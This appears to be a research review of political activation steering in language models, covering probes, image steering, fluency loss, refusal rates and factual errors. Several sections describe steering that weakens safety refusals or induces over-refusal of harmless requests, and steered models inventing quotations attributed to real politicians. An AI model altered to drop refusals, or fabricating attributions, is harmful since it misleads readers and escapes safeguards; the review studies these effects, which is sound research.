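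The same kind of vector therefore changed free text, barely moved a forced vote, and changed bias labels in different directions for different models. But the tasks differ in content as well as format. To isolate the effect of format, a researcher would have to use one vector at one strength and ask for the model's position on the same issue as an A/B choice, a degree of agreement and an essay.

### European politics

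Asking the PCT's propositions in Slovenian tests the vector in another language but not in another political system. The available evidence on a change of political system is about reading a direction, which is easier than steering with it. Reading a direction θ in a new setting requires only that the projection θ·x still rises with ideology there. Steering also requires that adding αθ changes what the model writes.

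Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, a thesis from Brown University, trained probes to predict the left-right positions of 695 members of the European Parliament who served between 1999 and 2004. Political scientists had estimated these positions from the members' votes, with a method close to the one behind the US scores. The table gives the rank correlation for the best attention head in each model:

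| Probe | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress, 2019–2021 | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| European Parliament, 1999–2004 | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |
| US Congress, names only | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |

The European signal is real but much weaker. Nourji suggests that English training text mentions members of the European Parliament less often, and that left and right in Europe may not match the American liberal-conservative axis. The members also came from 15 countries, and much of the text about them is in other languages. The age of the data isn't the main reason, because probes for the US Congresses of the same period scored between 0.798 and 0.874.

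For the names-only test, Nourji asked the models to spell American lawmakers' names backwards. The activations still predicted the lawmakers' ideology, and did so better than activations from openly political prompts predicted the Europeans' ideology. Much of what these probes detect is evidently the model's associations with particular names.

The attention heads that best predicted ideology in the US were mostly the same as in Europe. Across all heads, the two rankings correlated at 0.85 to 0.92, compared with 0.48 to 0.62 when one of the rankings came from the names-only test. This suggests that the models process US and European politics in similar places. The directions may still differ, because a head outputs many numbers and two probes on the same head can rely on different ones.

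Nourji leaves steering to future work. A first step would be to apply the American probes, unchanged, to the European politicians. If the probes ranked them correctly, the next step would be to add the American direction while the model writes about European policy.

### From text to images

Zhang's thesis covers both reading and steering in images, in two different models. Qwen3-VL converts an image into a sequence of vectors and processes them in the same layers as words. Zhang projected the resulting activations onto a political direction learned from text alone and averaged the scores over each image.

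The scores for 550 official portraits of members of Congress correlated with the members' voting scores at 0.54. The scores for 1,367 pictures that members had posted on Twitter, averaged by member, correlated at 0.58. Zhang points out that the model may recognise many of the faces, which would make the portraits another form of the names-only test. The Twitter pictures include crowds, graphics and memes, so they are somewhat better evidence that the direction also responds to political imagery. When Zhang applied the direction to 25,000 stock photographs, cowboys and cattle scored as conservative, and Pride symbols and public transport as liberal. These photographs have no true political labels, so the accuracy of their scores cannot be calculated.

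Zhang steered Janus-Pro, which generates images one token at a time with the same network it uses for text. Zhang added the text direction while the model generated an image from the prompt "A politician". Steering left gave the figure a softer, more relaxed expression, and steering right gave it a stiffer posture and a sterner face. With the prompt "Hillary Clinton" and strengths of ±100, steering left put her in a crowd under bright spotlights, wearing a high-collared Zhongshan suit, a style associated with Mao. Steering right produced a darker picture of her in a black leather jacket.

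The evidence for steering consists of a few example pictures. Nobody rated them without knowing how they had been steered, and there is no comparison with random vectors of the same length, which might also change clothes and lighting. The vector was trained on a left-right scale derived from votes in the US Congress, where being further left doesn't imply Maoism. The Zhongshan suit that appears at a strength of 100 may therefore come from associations that have little to do with that scale.

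## What does strong steering do to fluency and general ability?

Several of the studies above limited their steering strength to preserve the model's coherence and accuracy. Kim and colleagues stopped at α = ±30 because most essays beyond that point were incoherent. Anthropic kept its political tests of Claude 3 Sonnet to steering strengths between −5 and 5, where the model's accuracy held up fairly well.

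### Why the text breaks down

Training adapts each layer to the activations that earlier layers normally produce. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that these activations lie close to a manifold, a thin region of the activation space. Weak steering keeps activations near this region, but strong steering moves them to parts of the space that training never covered, where later layers process them unreliably.

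A rough calculation shows how far steering can push an activation outside its normal range. Suppose an activation of 4,096 numbers has length L and varies equally in every direction. Its standard deviation along any one direction is then L/√4096, or L/64, so adding a steering vector of length L/2 shifts it by 32 standard deviations. The true figure could be much lower, because real activations vary more in some directions than in others, and a political direction may be one of the more variable ones.

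The vector also crowds out what the activation already contained, because later layers rescale activations to a standard size. The table shows this for a vector at right angles to the activation:

| Vector length relative to the activation | Angle by which the activation turns | Original activation's size after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11° | 98% |
| 0.5 | 27° | 89% |
| 1 | 45° | 71% |
| 2 | 63° | 45% |
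| 5 | 79° | 20% |

The output usually gets worse in stages. At moderate strengths it becomes one-sided, as strongly partisan words replace milder ones. With more steering, the same few words become the most likely choices at every step, so the text starts to repeat itself. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) adds that steering suppresses the continuations the model would normally choose, which can make the model produce repetitive sequences. Finally, the vector influences the output more than the prompt does, and the text stops being language. In Hu and colleagues' example about inheritance, the answer went through the first two stages, changing from balanced to enthusiastic and then to "agree agree".

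Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that, at a steering strength of 200, the most likely next words included "horrifying", "murderous" and "deadly" for an "evil" vector, and "ecstatic" and "laughter" for a joy vector. These words fit the concepts, but a model limited to them can't form a sentence.

They also derived how fast the damage grows. Their measure is cross-entropy, which is higher the worse a model predicts real text. In their simplified model, weak steering raises it by approximately

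½Vα²

where V measures how unevenly the vector changes the scores of the likely next words. If it raised every score equally, V would be zero and the probabilities would stay the same. Doubling α quadruples this loss but only doubles the shift in the log-odds of a right-leaning answer, so weak steering gives more change of stance for the same damage. The researchers found the expected U-shaped curve around zero in real models, using a million tokens of web text. At very high strengths the loss levelled off, because the predictions no longer depended on the input.

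Some of this loss comes from the change in stance itself rather than from damage to the model. A model steered to the right should predict left-wing articles less well, which raises its cross-entropy on them.

Beyond some point, stronger steering damages the text more while adding less of the intended effect. *A Coin Flip Per Token* reports that the effects of steering for less toxicity, more fear or more sadness levelled off, while repetition and perplexity increased sharply. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if ten tokens were equally likely.

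*Why Steering Works* describes the decline in ability with a factor between 0 and 1. For a positive strength m it is

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₊)²/L₊)^(−p₊)

With made-up values of m₊ = 0, L₊ = 4 and p₊ = 1, D falls from 1 without steering to 0.8 at strength 1, 0.5 at strength 2 and 0.2 at strength 4. Negative strengths have their own parameters, so a model may tolerate more steering in one direction than in the other. Consistent with this, Gurgurov and colleagues found that many answers in Turkish became unusable only under steering to the left.

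### Damage from length and damage from direction

Random vectors of the same length as the political vector are the control for a shift in stance. They can also separate the damage that any vector of that length would cause from the damage specific to the political direction. If the political vector lowers exam accuracy by 6 percentage points and random vectors lower it by 4, about 2 points are specific to the political direction.

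Anthropic's results point to general damage, since accuracy collapsed at about the same strength for all 29 features. Other studies found side effects that depend on the steering direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that answers stayed about the same length when the model was steered for honesty, but grew from about 360 to about 1,000 tokens at high strengths under one method of steering for compassion.

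*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses steering vectors that make a model judge arguments by their logical form rather than their content. Fluency was largely intact at strengths of 0.4 to 0.6 on the study's own scale, but clearly worse from 0.8. Performance fell much more on tasks that required factual knowledge than on tasks in formal logic, as one would expect from a vector that suppresses content.

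By analogy, a political vector could do the most harm to answers about history, economics or law. An overall score can hide this. MMLU, the exam-style benchmark that Anthropic used, covers 57 subjects, so if five of them lost 10 points each, the average would fall by only 0.9 points.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested whether the intended effect of steering is just a by-product of damage to the model. It applied CAA to four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one each from the Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. The seven target behaviours included sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, but not political stance. On average, steering changed the probability of the target answer by 12.4 percentage points in the intended direction.

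Raj compared the learned vector with random vectors of the same length, vectors from training pairs with shuffled labels, and random vectors scaled to disturb unrelated predictions as much as the learned vector did. All three controls had an average effect near zero. The change in behaviour therefore came from the learned direction, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the loss of ability was general damage and how much was specific.

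### Coherence and accuracy under automatic steering

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) measures the loss in performance from steering with Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. A user describes a behaviour, such as "be funny". The tool generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that distinguish the two kinds, and sets those features to new values.

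The researchers tested 14 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, both from 2024. None was political, though they included being persuasive, diplomatic and authoritative. For each behaviour, the models answered 171 MMLU questions, three per subject, and explained their reasoning before choosing an option. GPT-4o-mini then rated the coherence of each explanation from 1 to 5 and how well it showed the requested behaviour:

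| Measure | 8B, unsteered | 8B, steered | 70B, unsteered | 70B, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 2.78 | 3.34 | 3.09 | 3.57 |
| Coherence | 4.57 | 2.24 | 4.95 | 3.89 |
| Correct answers | 64.1% | 46.3% | 85.5% | 73.4% |

In the 8B model, steering raised the behaviour score by about half a point and lowered coherence by more than two points. A coherence rating of 2 means the text has some recognisable relevant ideas but no clear structure. Asking for the behaviour in the prompt instead did not lower coherence or accuracy, so the behaviours themselves were not the cause. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) also found much lower coherence under steering than under prompting.

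The larger model lost less, but its size may not be the reason. Sprejer and colleagues used only the tool's default strength, which may have steered the 70B model less strongly. Weaker steering might also have caused much less damage in both models.

The damage varied greatly between behaviours. When steered to be educational, the 8B model answered only 24.7% of the questions correctly, about the same as guessing among four options. It scored 32.2% when steered to be humorous, 61.4% when steered to be persuasive and 60.8% when steered to be diplomatic. The last two behaviours are probably the closest to political steering. However, the tool chose different features and values for each behaviour, so the differences in accuracy may reflect the strength of the steering as well as its direction.

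Coherence and accuracy were correlated across individual answers, at 0.302 in the 8B model and 0.307 in the 70B model. Answers with a coherence score near 1 were correct 30 to 35% of the time, compared with 70 to 90% for answers with a score of 5. Sprejer and colleagues conclude that steering disrupts reasoning as well as wording.

The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it may seem. A correlation of 0.3 corresponds to about 9% of the variance, though a correlation can't get very high when each answer is either right or wrong. Hard questions may cause both confused explanations and wrong answers, even without steering. The researchers also counted responses without a final-answer tag as wrong, and incoherent responses often lacked the tag. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from failing to state an answer rather than failing to work one out.

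### Where the breakdown begins

A strength sweep on Qwen3.5-27B, a newer and larger model than those in most political studies, shows how suddenly text can collapse. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* added vectors derived from training on insecure computer code at layers 0 to 15 and tested the model on 313 prompts. A judge model rated each answer's coherence from 0 to 100, and answers above 50 counted as coherent:

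| Strength | Coherent answers | Average coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 (100%) | 94.1 |
| 3 | 63 (20%) | 26.4 |
| 5 | 4 (1%) | 4.3 |

One answer at strength 3 begins with the same formatting marker repeated four times. At strength 5, the answer to the same prompt begins with a line break and end-of-text markers.

This model can also stay coherent at strength 3. In a control experiment, the researchers added vectors derived from secure code to layers 22 to 25 at that strength, and all 313 answers were coherent. The two experiments used different vectors, which may have had different lengths. They also changed different numbers of layers, sixteen in the first and four in the control. If each addition were 5% of the activation's length and all of them pointed the same way, sixteen additions would total 80% and four would total 20%.

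In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the useful steering strength for an SAE feature about the Eiffel Tower at layer 15 is about half the typical length of an activation there. With weaker steering, the model hardly mentions the tower, and with much stronger steering, it produces strings such as "E E E". Fluency has already dropped considerably at the useful strength. The strengths in the Qwen sweep are multiples of a raw vector, so comparing them with this figure requires the vector's length relative to the activations.

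The typical length of an activation in Llama 3.1 8B is roughly equal to the layer number. A steering vector of length 8 is therefore about 53% of the typical activation length at layer 15 and 30% at layer 27. Activation lengths differ in other models.

Steering vectors of the same length relative to the activation can still do different amounts of damage. Adding a vector half as long as the activation turns the activation by 27° if the two are at right angles, but not at all if they point the same way. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) therefore compares steering methods at the same angle, then varies the activation's length separately to test how it affects the text's stability.

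The best layer differs between models too. Raj found steering most effective at layers 11 to 16 of 32 in the Llama and Mistral models, but at layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5. *Steering Towards Fairness* avoided the last layers because they mainly influence fluency, so steering there could harm the writing with little effect on the stance.

The strength at which steering breaks the output depends on the prompt, even for one vector at one layer. With the Eiffel Tower feature, a strength of 11 produces gibberish in response to "Who are you?" but a readable answer that mentions the tower when the user asks for business ideas. At a strength of 8, steering works well on the first prompt and has no obvious effect on the second. A strength that is safe on average can therefore fail on some prompts.

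### What political studies measure

Few political steering studies measure general ability. Anthropic's experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet measured it with MMLU and PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. Kim and colleagues checked whether essays were coherent, and Gurgurov and colleagues counted unusable answers. *Bias Beyond Borders* scored the quality of each response by its length, coherence and variety of vocabulary.

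Fluency measures can detect repetition and broken sentences, but not a wrong calculation or a false date in a fluent answer. Ability tests can also miss damage. Raj selected steering strengths that caused little loss on MMLU and two other multiple-choice benchmarks, then tested the same settings on other tasks. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average, and by more with stronger steering. Accuracy on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, fell by 10.2 percentage points on average. However, the mathematics test had only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 settings.

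Multiple-choice tests also can't detect when a model fails to stop writing. When Raj asked for free text under the selected settings, some answers, all from Llama 3.1, did not end within 4,096 tokens.

### How broken text distorts stance scores

A judge model that gives broken essays a neutral 4 can create a large apparent shift. Suppose essays average 2.5 on a scale from 1 (liberal) to 7 (conservative), and steering breaks 40% of them but leaves the rest unchanged. The new average is

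0.6 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.1

This looks like a 0.6-point move to the right. Broken text can also exaggerate a shift, since a judge may give the top score to an essay that only repeats "freedom".

The formula for bias reduction in *Bias Beyond Borders* has a similar weakness:

|original bias| − |steered bias|

If a model starts at −4 on a political axis and steering scrambles its answers until they average 0, the formula gives a reduction of 4, the same as for a model that now gives moderate answers. The separate quality score is needed to distinguish the two cases.

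Leaving out broken essays removes the false scores but can understate the shift if the essays that move furthest are also the first to break. Studies should therefore report the number of excluded answers next to the result. Comparing the same prompts at every setting also helps. Raj did this by dropping all three versions of an answer (steered each way and unsteered) whenever one of them failed to end, which removed 12 of 288 sets.

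### Comparing vectors at the same level of damage

A stance shift means more if we know how much damage came with it. In this made-up example, two vectors move the average essay to the right by different amounts:

| Strength, relative to activation length | Shift with vector A | Coherent essays with A | Shift with vector B | Coherent essays with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | 99% | 0.2 | 99% |
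| 20% | 0.8 | 90% | 0.5 | 98% |
| 30% | 1.2 | 60% | 0.9 | 96% |
| 40% | 1.3 | 25% | 1.1 | 85% |

Vector A shifts the stance more than vector B at every strength. But if at least 95% of the essays must be coherent, A can shift it by only 0.3 points and B by 0.9, so B is better for practical use.

Similarly, Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend first finding the highest strength at which the text doesn't degenerate, then searching below it for the strongest effect that keeps quality loss within a fixed limit. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) also limits strength by damage, raising α in steps up to 70 and stopping once its measure of degradation exceeds 0.05.

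Raj's version adds a test on new data. For each model, behaviour and direction, 56 combinations in all, Raj chose the strength with the largest effect that kept the loss on each of the three benchmarks within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj then fixed the setting and measured both the effect and the loss on new questions:

| Allowed loss | Combinations with a usable strength | Of these, passed on new questions |
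|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The effects averaged 12.5 percentage points on the questions used for selection and 12.4 on the new ones. Most failures came from exceeding the limit on lost ability.

Random noise probably explains some of the failures at the 1-point limit, as Raj acknowledges. The test required the lower end of a confidence interval, not just the measured loss, to stay within the limit. If steering changed the result on 5% of 1,500 questions, half for better and half for worse, the true loss would be zero. But the standard error would be about 0.6 points, putting the lower end of the interval about 1 point below zero. A harmless vector could therefore fail, so testing against a limit this strict requires many more questions.

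For political steering, the researcher would choose the strength separately for left and right, because the model may start off-centre and break down sooner in one direction. The test for damage should include essays as well as exam questions, and the final stance scores should come from policy questions not used to choose the strength.

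## Does steering make a model refuse more or less?

Steering can make a model refuse to answer without making its writing worse. A reply such as "I can't take a side on this" is fluent and on topic, so a coherence rating won't detect the refusal. The effect of steering on the number of refusals differs a lot between models.

### Gemma switches sides, Llama refuses

Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compared two open models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B IT. They used 1,000 two-option questions that Anthropic had published to test for liberal views, 874 to build steering vectors and the other 126 to test the models. They classed each response as liberal, conservative or null. Null covers refusals and any other failure to pick an option, so the refusal rate may be lower than the null rate.

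The first experiment tested whether prompts alone could change the models' answers. Each of its nine conditions combined a persona (the model itself, a liberal or a conservative) with a liberal argument, a conservative argument or no argument. The persona affected the answers more than the argument did. Gemma adopted both political personas readily. Llama often refused to answer as a conservative, especially on contentious social issues, although the null rate did not exceed 22% on any topic.

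The researchers then steered both models toward conservative answers, at layer 14 in Llama and layer 20 in Gemma. They used CAA and a method called Steering Target Atoms (STA), which builds the vector from selected SAE features. The multiplier ran from 0 to −5, and they repeated each test five times. The average share of null responses was:

| Model | CAA | CAA, with an argument in the prompt | STA | STA, with an argument in the prompt |
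|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B IT | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 7.34% | 8.10% | 10.52% | 5.53% |

As steering got stronger, Gemma gave steadily more conservative answers, while Llama mostly gave more refusals. Llama's answers had also moved less in a preliminary test of different layers, where steering lowered the probability of a liberal answer from 96% to 80% in Llama and from nearly 100% to 45% in Gemma. Part of this gap may come from the scale of the vectors, since the same multiplier may not push both models equally hard.

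### How a political vector can affect refusal

Refusal depends partly on its own direction in the model's activations. Arditi and colleagues (2024) showed that activation steering can either strengthen or weaken refusal in various models (cited in O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024, *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*).

Let u be a political direction and r the refusal direction, both of length 1. Adding αu to an activation changes its component along r by

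α(u·r)

If the political and refusal directions are at right angles, u·r is zero and political steering doesn't change the component along the refusal direction. If they overlap, political steering also moves the model along the refusal direction. Reversing the sign of α reverses this effect, so a vector that causes refusals when it steers the model politically right should prevent some when it steers the model left.

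Even a modest overlap could matter. By the rough calculation in the previous section, a vector half as long as the activation shifts it by 32 standard deviations. If the vector's cosine similarity with r is 0.2, the shift along r is a fifth of that, or 6.4 standard deviations. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/64, which would give a shift of only half a standard deviation.

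Such an overlap could come from the training texts. If a model has learned to decline requests about gender identity, and the right-leaning texts raise that subject more often, the average difference between the two sides may include part of the refusal direction. But overlap between vectors predicts side effects poorly, so refusals still need to be counted even when u·r has been measured.

Refusals can also increase when there is no overlap at all. Suppose a vector only makes the liberal answer less likely, cutting its weight to a tenth. The probability it loses goes to the other responses in proportion to how likely they already were. In this made-up example, two models start with the same share of liberal answers:

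| Model | Liberal | Refusal | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, unsteered | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| A, steered | 47% | 42% | 11% |
| B, unsteered | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| B, steered | 47% | 11% | 42% |

After steering, model A often refuses and model B often gives conservative answers, although the vector did the same thing to both. Llama and Gemma may differ in this way. If so, the vector doesn't explain the difference, and we still need to find out why refusal is Llama's next most likely response.

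### A lack of political knowledge or a result of safety training?

Kabir and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call ideological depth, which combines a model's ability to follow political instructions without failing and the richness of its internal political features. They conclude that Llama refuses because it lacks the features needed to argue from a conservative position, not because of sophisticated safety rules. They argue that a shallow model's refusals are unpredictable, even though they may make it look safer.

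Part of this is true by definition, because a model that refuses political instructions counts as shallow whatever the reason. The rest of the claim is that refusals go together with a lack of political features, and two models are a very small sample for testing that.

The evidence on features is also weaker than the headline figure suggests. Gemma is said to activate about 7.3 times as many distinct political features as Llama, but this is the ratio for an average test statement, and it appears to count every feature the statement activated, political or not. Over all 126 statements, Gemma activated 18,458 different features and Llama 4,412, a ratio of about 4. The researchers found 334 features in Gemma and 167 in Llama that responded more strongly to one side's texts than to the other's, a ratio of 2.

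Some of the remaining gap may come from the autoencoders. Both have about 131,000 features, but the one for Llama was made for the base model, so it may fit the Instruct version less well. An autoencoder's design also affects how many features are active at once. Kabir and colleagues acknowledge that autoencoders depend heavily on their training data, but consider these two similar enough to compare.

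In their most direct test, Kabir and colleagues set 71 political features in Gemma to zero and repeated the questions that came with arguments. Gemma had almost never refused before, but its null rate now rose on most topics, to as much as 17%. Many of the null responses were generic safety messages, and a smaller number failed to follow the instructions. The researchers take this as causal evidence that a model can refuse because it lacks a capability.

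The experiment shows that changing these features can cause refusals. To show that the loss of political knowledge causes them, it would need a comparison with removing 71 equally active features unrelated to politics, which Kabir and colleagues don't report. The selection may also have favoured features associated with liberal answers, in which case removing them would work partly like steering to the right. Since the researchers removed features only from Gemma, the experiment can't show why Llama refuses.

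The rival explanation is that developers train models to decline certain political requests. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu found substantially higher refusal rates in models developed in China than in those from other countries. This suggests that political refusals can depend on a developer's rules or legal environment, though it isn't direct evidence of how Meta trained Llama.

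Other experiments show that Llama 3.1 8B can produce conservative answers. Tam steered the Instruct model into opposing Medicare for All, and Gurgurov and colleagues found no unusable English answers when they steered the model to the right. Tam's comparison with the base model suggests that alignment training suppresses one-sided answers that the model could otherwise give. These studies used different prompts and vectors, so they don't rule out that the model is unable to give conservative answers on particular issues. But they make safety training a more likely reason than inability for most of Llama's refusals.

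The two explanations overlap. Kabir and colleagues think that once the political features were gone, Gemma lacked the knowledge it needed to answer, so it fell back on its general safety training and refused.

A simple test would be to ask Llama to summarise the conservative position on each question that it refuses to answer as a conservative. If the summaries are accurate, a lack of knowledge is an unlikely cause of the refusals, but if they are vague or wrong, the ideological-depth explanation becomes more plausible.

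### How refusals distort stance scores

Suppose a model answers 100 policy questions, and steering it to the right changes 60 left-leaning and 40 right-leaning answers into 20 left-leaning answers, 30 right-leaning answers and 50 refusals. Whether this looks like a success depends on the measure:

| Measure | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Number of right-leaning answers | 40 | 30 |
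| Right-leaning share of the answers given | 40% | 60% |
| Share of questions without a left-leaning answer | 40% | 80% |
| Average score (left −1, refusal 0, right +1) | −0.2 | +0.1 |

Three of the four measures move right even though the model gives fewer right-leaning answers than before. These totals would result if 40 left-leaning and 10 right-leaning answers became refusals and the rest stayed the same, so the model may not have switched sides on any question.

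We also can't recover the missing answers from the totals. The right-leaning share would be 30% if the model had answered all 50 refused questions from the left, and 80% if it had answered them all from the right. A report that gives only the 60% leaves out this range.

Kabir and colleagues avoid much of the problem by counting liberal, conservative and null responses separately. They also estimate each model's political position with an ideal-point model, which political scientists use to place legislators according to their votes. In its simplest form, the probability of a "yes" from respondent j on question k is

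P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼaₖ − bₖ))

where θⱼ is the respondent's position, aₖ is how strongly the question separates left from right, and bₖ is how hard it is to get a "yes". Because each question has its own a and b, the estimate can allow for a model answering only some of the questions. On these estimates, steering Gemma left and right produced two distinct clusters of positions, while Llama's positions overlapped.

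The method can still go wrong if the model refuses selectively. If it answers a question about abortion when its answer would lean left but refuses when its answer would lean right, the recorded answers will make it look more left-wing than it is. Adjusting for the question's difficulty will not correct this. It therefore helps to publish a table showing how many left-leaning answers stayed left, moved right or became refusals, and the same for right-leaning answers.

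### What happens when steering targets refusal

O'Brien and colleagues steered refusal deliberately in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model from 2024. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the model's sixth layer and found a feature that made it refuse more. They then held this feature at a fixed high value for every prompt. The table compares two values with a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before responding:

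| Measure | Unsteered | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Harmless requests refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| MMLU (exam-style questions) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% | 67.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

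The refusal figures come from WildGuard, a set of harmful and harmless requests. At the higher value, the model refused more than two thirds of the harmless requests, so the feature made it refuse more in general rather than helping it tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the benchmark answers, so refusals don't explain the lower scores. The model got more questions wrong, and on MMLU it picked option C far more often than the other options.

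Steering with a feature for Western philosophy tested whether the damage was specific to refusal. It made the model discuss philosophy in response to unrelated prompts, and in some cases it lowered the benchmark scores even more than steering with the refusal feature did. One answer credited the computer scientist Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. General damage from steering therefore explains the lower scores better than a trade-off between safety and ability does.

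The same pattern appeared in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Strengthening a refusal feature raised refusals of harmless WildGuard requests from 3.1% to 11.9% and lowered the MMLU score from 68.0% to 59.1%.

If forcing a philosophy feature to a high value can damage unrelated abilities, setting 71 political features to zero in the Gemma experiment might do so too, and that damage could explain some of the null responses. But strengthening a feature and removing one are different interventions, so only a control with other features can settle the question.

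### Do political vectors weaken safety refusals?

For a political vector, the reverse problem would be a model that stops refusing requests it should refuse. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, provide a way to look for such effects. They call a steering method specific if it changes only the intended behaviour, and they test this in three ways:

- General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities stay the same.
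- Control specificity means that closely related behaviour stays the same.
- Robust specificity means that this related behaviour also holds up on unfamiliar or adversarial inputs.

In one study, steering methods designed to reduce refusals of harmless requests mostly caused no significant change in fluency or in MMLU and GSM8K scores. The study used four Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. One exception was a directly optimised vector in Qwen2.5 7B, which lowered MMLU accuracy from 62% to 33%. Overall, these results are much better than O'Brien and colleagues', possibly because the steering methods and strengths differed.

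The study shows that steering a model for a harmless purpose can make it less likely to refuse unsafe requests, even when its general abilities seem intact.

Goyal and Daumé did not test political vectors, and the political studies by Kim, Gurgurov, Tam, Kabir and their colleagues don't report tests with harmful requests. There is therefore no good evidence yet on whether steering a model left or right weakens its safety refusals. One direction could increase refusals while the other reduces them, so averaging the two could hide the effect. A proper test would compare refusals of harmful requests, ordinary policy questions and harmless but sensitive questions, separately for left and right steering, with random vectors of the same length as a control.

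## Does a politically steered model get facts and sources wrong?

A steered answer can be fluent and on topic but still false, and ratings of political slant don't measure accuracy. When Kim and colleagues steered essays on climate change and trust in science, GPT-4o rated only how liberal or conservative each essay was, so one full of errors could get the same score as an accurate one.

An answer can be wrong or misleading in four ways, and each needs its own check:

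| Error | What goes wrong | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | The text contradicts settled evidence, for example on whether vaccines cause autism | Ask questions with known answers |
| Invented source | The text credits a quotation, study or article to someone who never produced it, even if the claim itself is true | Trace each attribution |
| Selective evidence | Every statement is true, but all of them favour one side | Compare the text with a fuller account of the evidence |
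| Lost general knowledge | The model gets questions wrong that have nothing to do with politics | Run exam-style benchmarks |

Strong steering can cause a loss of general knowledge whatever the vector represents. The main evidence on political steering concerns invented sources.

### Real people, untraceable statements

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct along a party direction learned from lawmakers' tweets, at a strength of 15 to 30% of the activation's length. The prompts were 150 unfinished sentences on subjects where the two parties strongly disagree, such as health care, taxes and affirmative action. Either side could plausibly finish each sentence.

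In some cases Tam describes, steering reversed the model's stance. The model completed "Raising the minimum wage to $15 would" with long-term benefits for workers when steered left, and with a cost of about $1,200 a year for the average family when steered right.

In other cases, the continuations differed in their style of argument and the authorities they relied on. Both continuations of "Repealing Obamacare would" opposed repeal. The left-steered one quoted Harry Reid, a former Democratic leader in the Senate, calling repeal "reckless", while the right-steered one listed health organisations that opposed it. Listing health organisations isn't typically conservative, so this example could equally count as a failure to change the model's stance.

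Tam considers the third pattern, invented attributions, the most harmful. At 15%, the weakest setting, steering the model to the right made it continue "Medicare for All would" with a quotation attributed to Mo Brooks, a Republican congressman from Alabama, predicting a massive tax increase, "likely in the range of 20–30%". Brooks is a real politician from the expected party, but Tam could not trace the statement to him.

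At 20%, steering left produced a statement attributed to Barack Obama at a Democratic fundraiser, calling the expansion of the Supreme Court a "grave threat" to democracy. At 30%, steering right turned a sentence about Bernie Sanders into a newspaper column attributed to the conservative commentator Michael Barone. On others of the 150 prompts, steering left produced untraceable statements attributed to the doctors Anthony Fauci, Rochelle Walensky, Peter Hotez and Leana Wen and to the Democratic senator Debbie Stabenow. Steering right produced untraceable statements attributed to the doctors Marc Siegel and Paul Offit.

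Tam argues that readers find such claims hard to verify and easy to believe. Someone who looks up Mo Brooks will find that the name, party and state are correct, which makes the quotation look more reliable.

Tam distinguishes these inventions from ordinary hallucinations, which are random failures of recall. On this view, the party direction also encodes who speaks for which side. Most of the examples have a simpler explanation, though. The steering may change only the text's stance, and a text that opposes Medicare for All would naturally quote a Republican.

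The Supreme Court example is better evidence for Tam's view. Steering the model left produced a Democratic speaker but not support for a larger court, so the vector may have affected the choice of speaker separately from the stance. But this is only one completion, and some speakers are harder to match to a party. Offit, for instance, is known mainly as a vaccine scientist rather than as a conservative. A better test would be to take all the completions in which the stance didn't move and count how often the speaker's party still matched the direction of steering.

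### Questions without political content

Tam also steered the model at 15% on five questions that don't mention politics. The answer about what the American Dream means today changed completely. When steered left, the model mentioned a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates on how people had used the ideal to justify the brutal treatment of people of color. When steered right, it mentioned an episode of *The Federalist Radio Hour* about liberty and a book on what keeps the country together.

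Steering also changed the recommended places to live. The left-steered list contained Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle, with comments on music, food trucks and technology companies. The right-steered list contained Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa, chosen for their low costs.

Left and right steering also produced different answers to a question about the biggest challenge facing young people, but the answers don't fit party lines well. The left-steered answer mentioned mental health, climate change and economic uncertainty. The right-steered one mentioned affordable housing, education and jobs that pay a living wage, which are at least as typical of Democrats as of Republicans.

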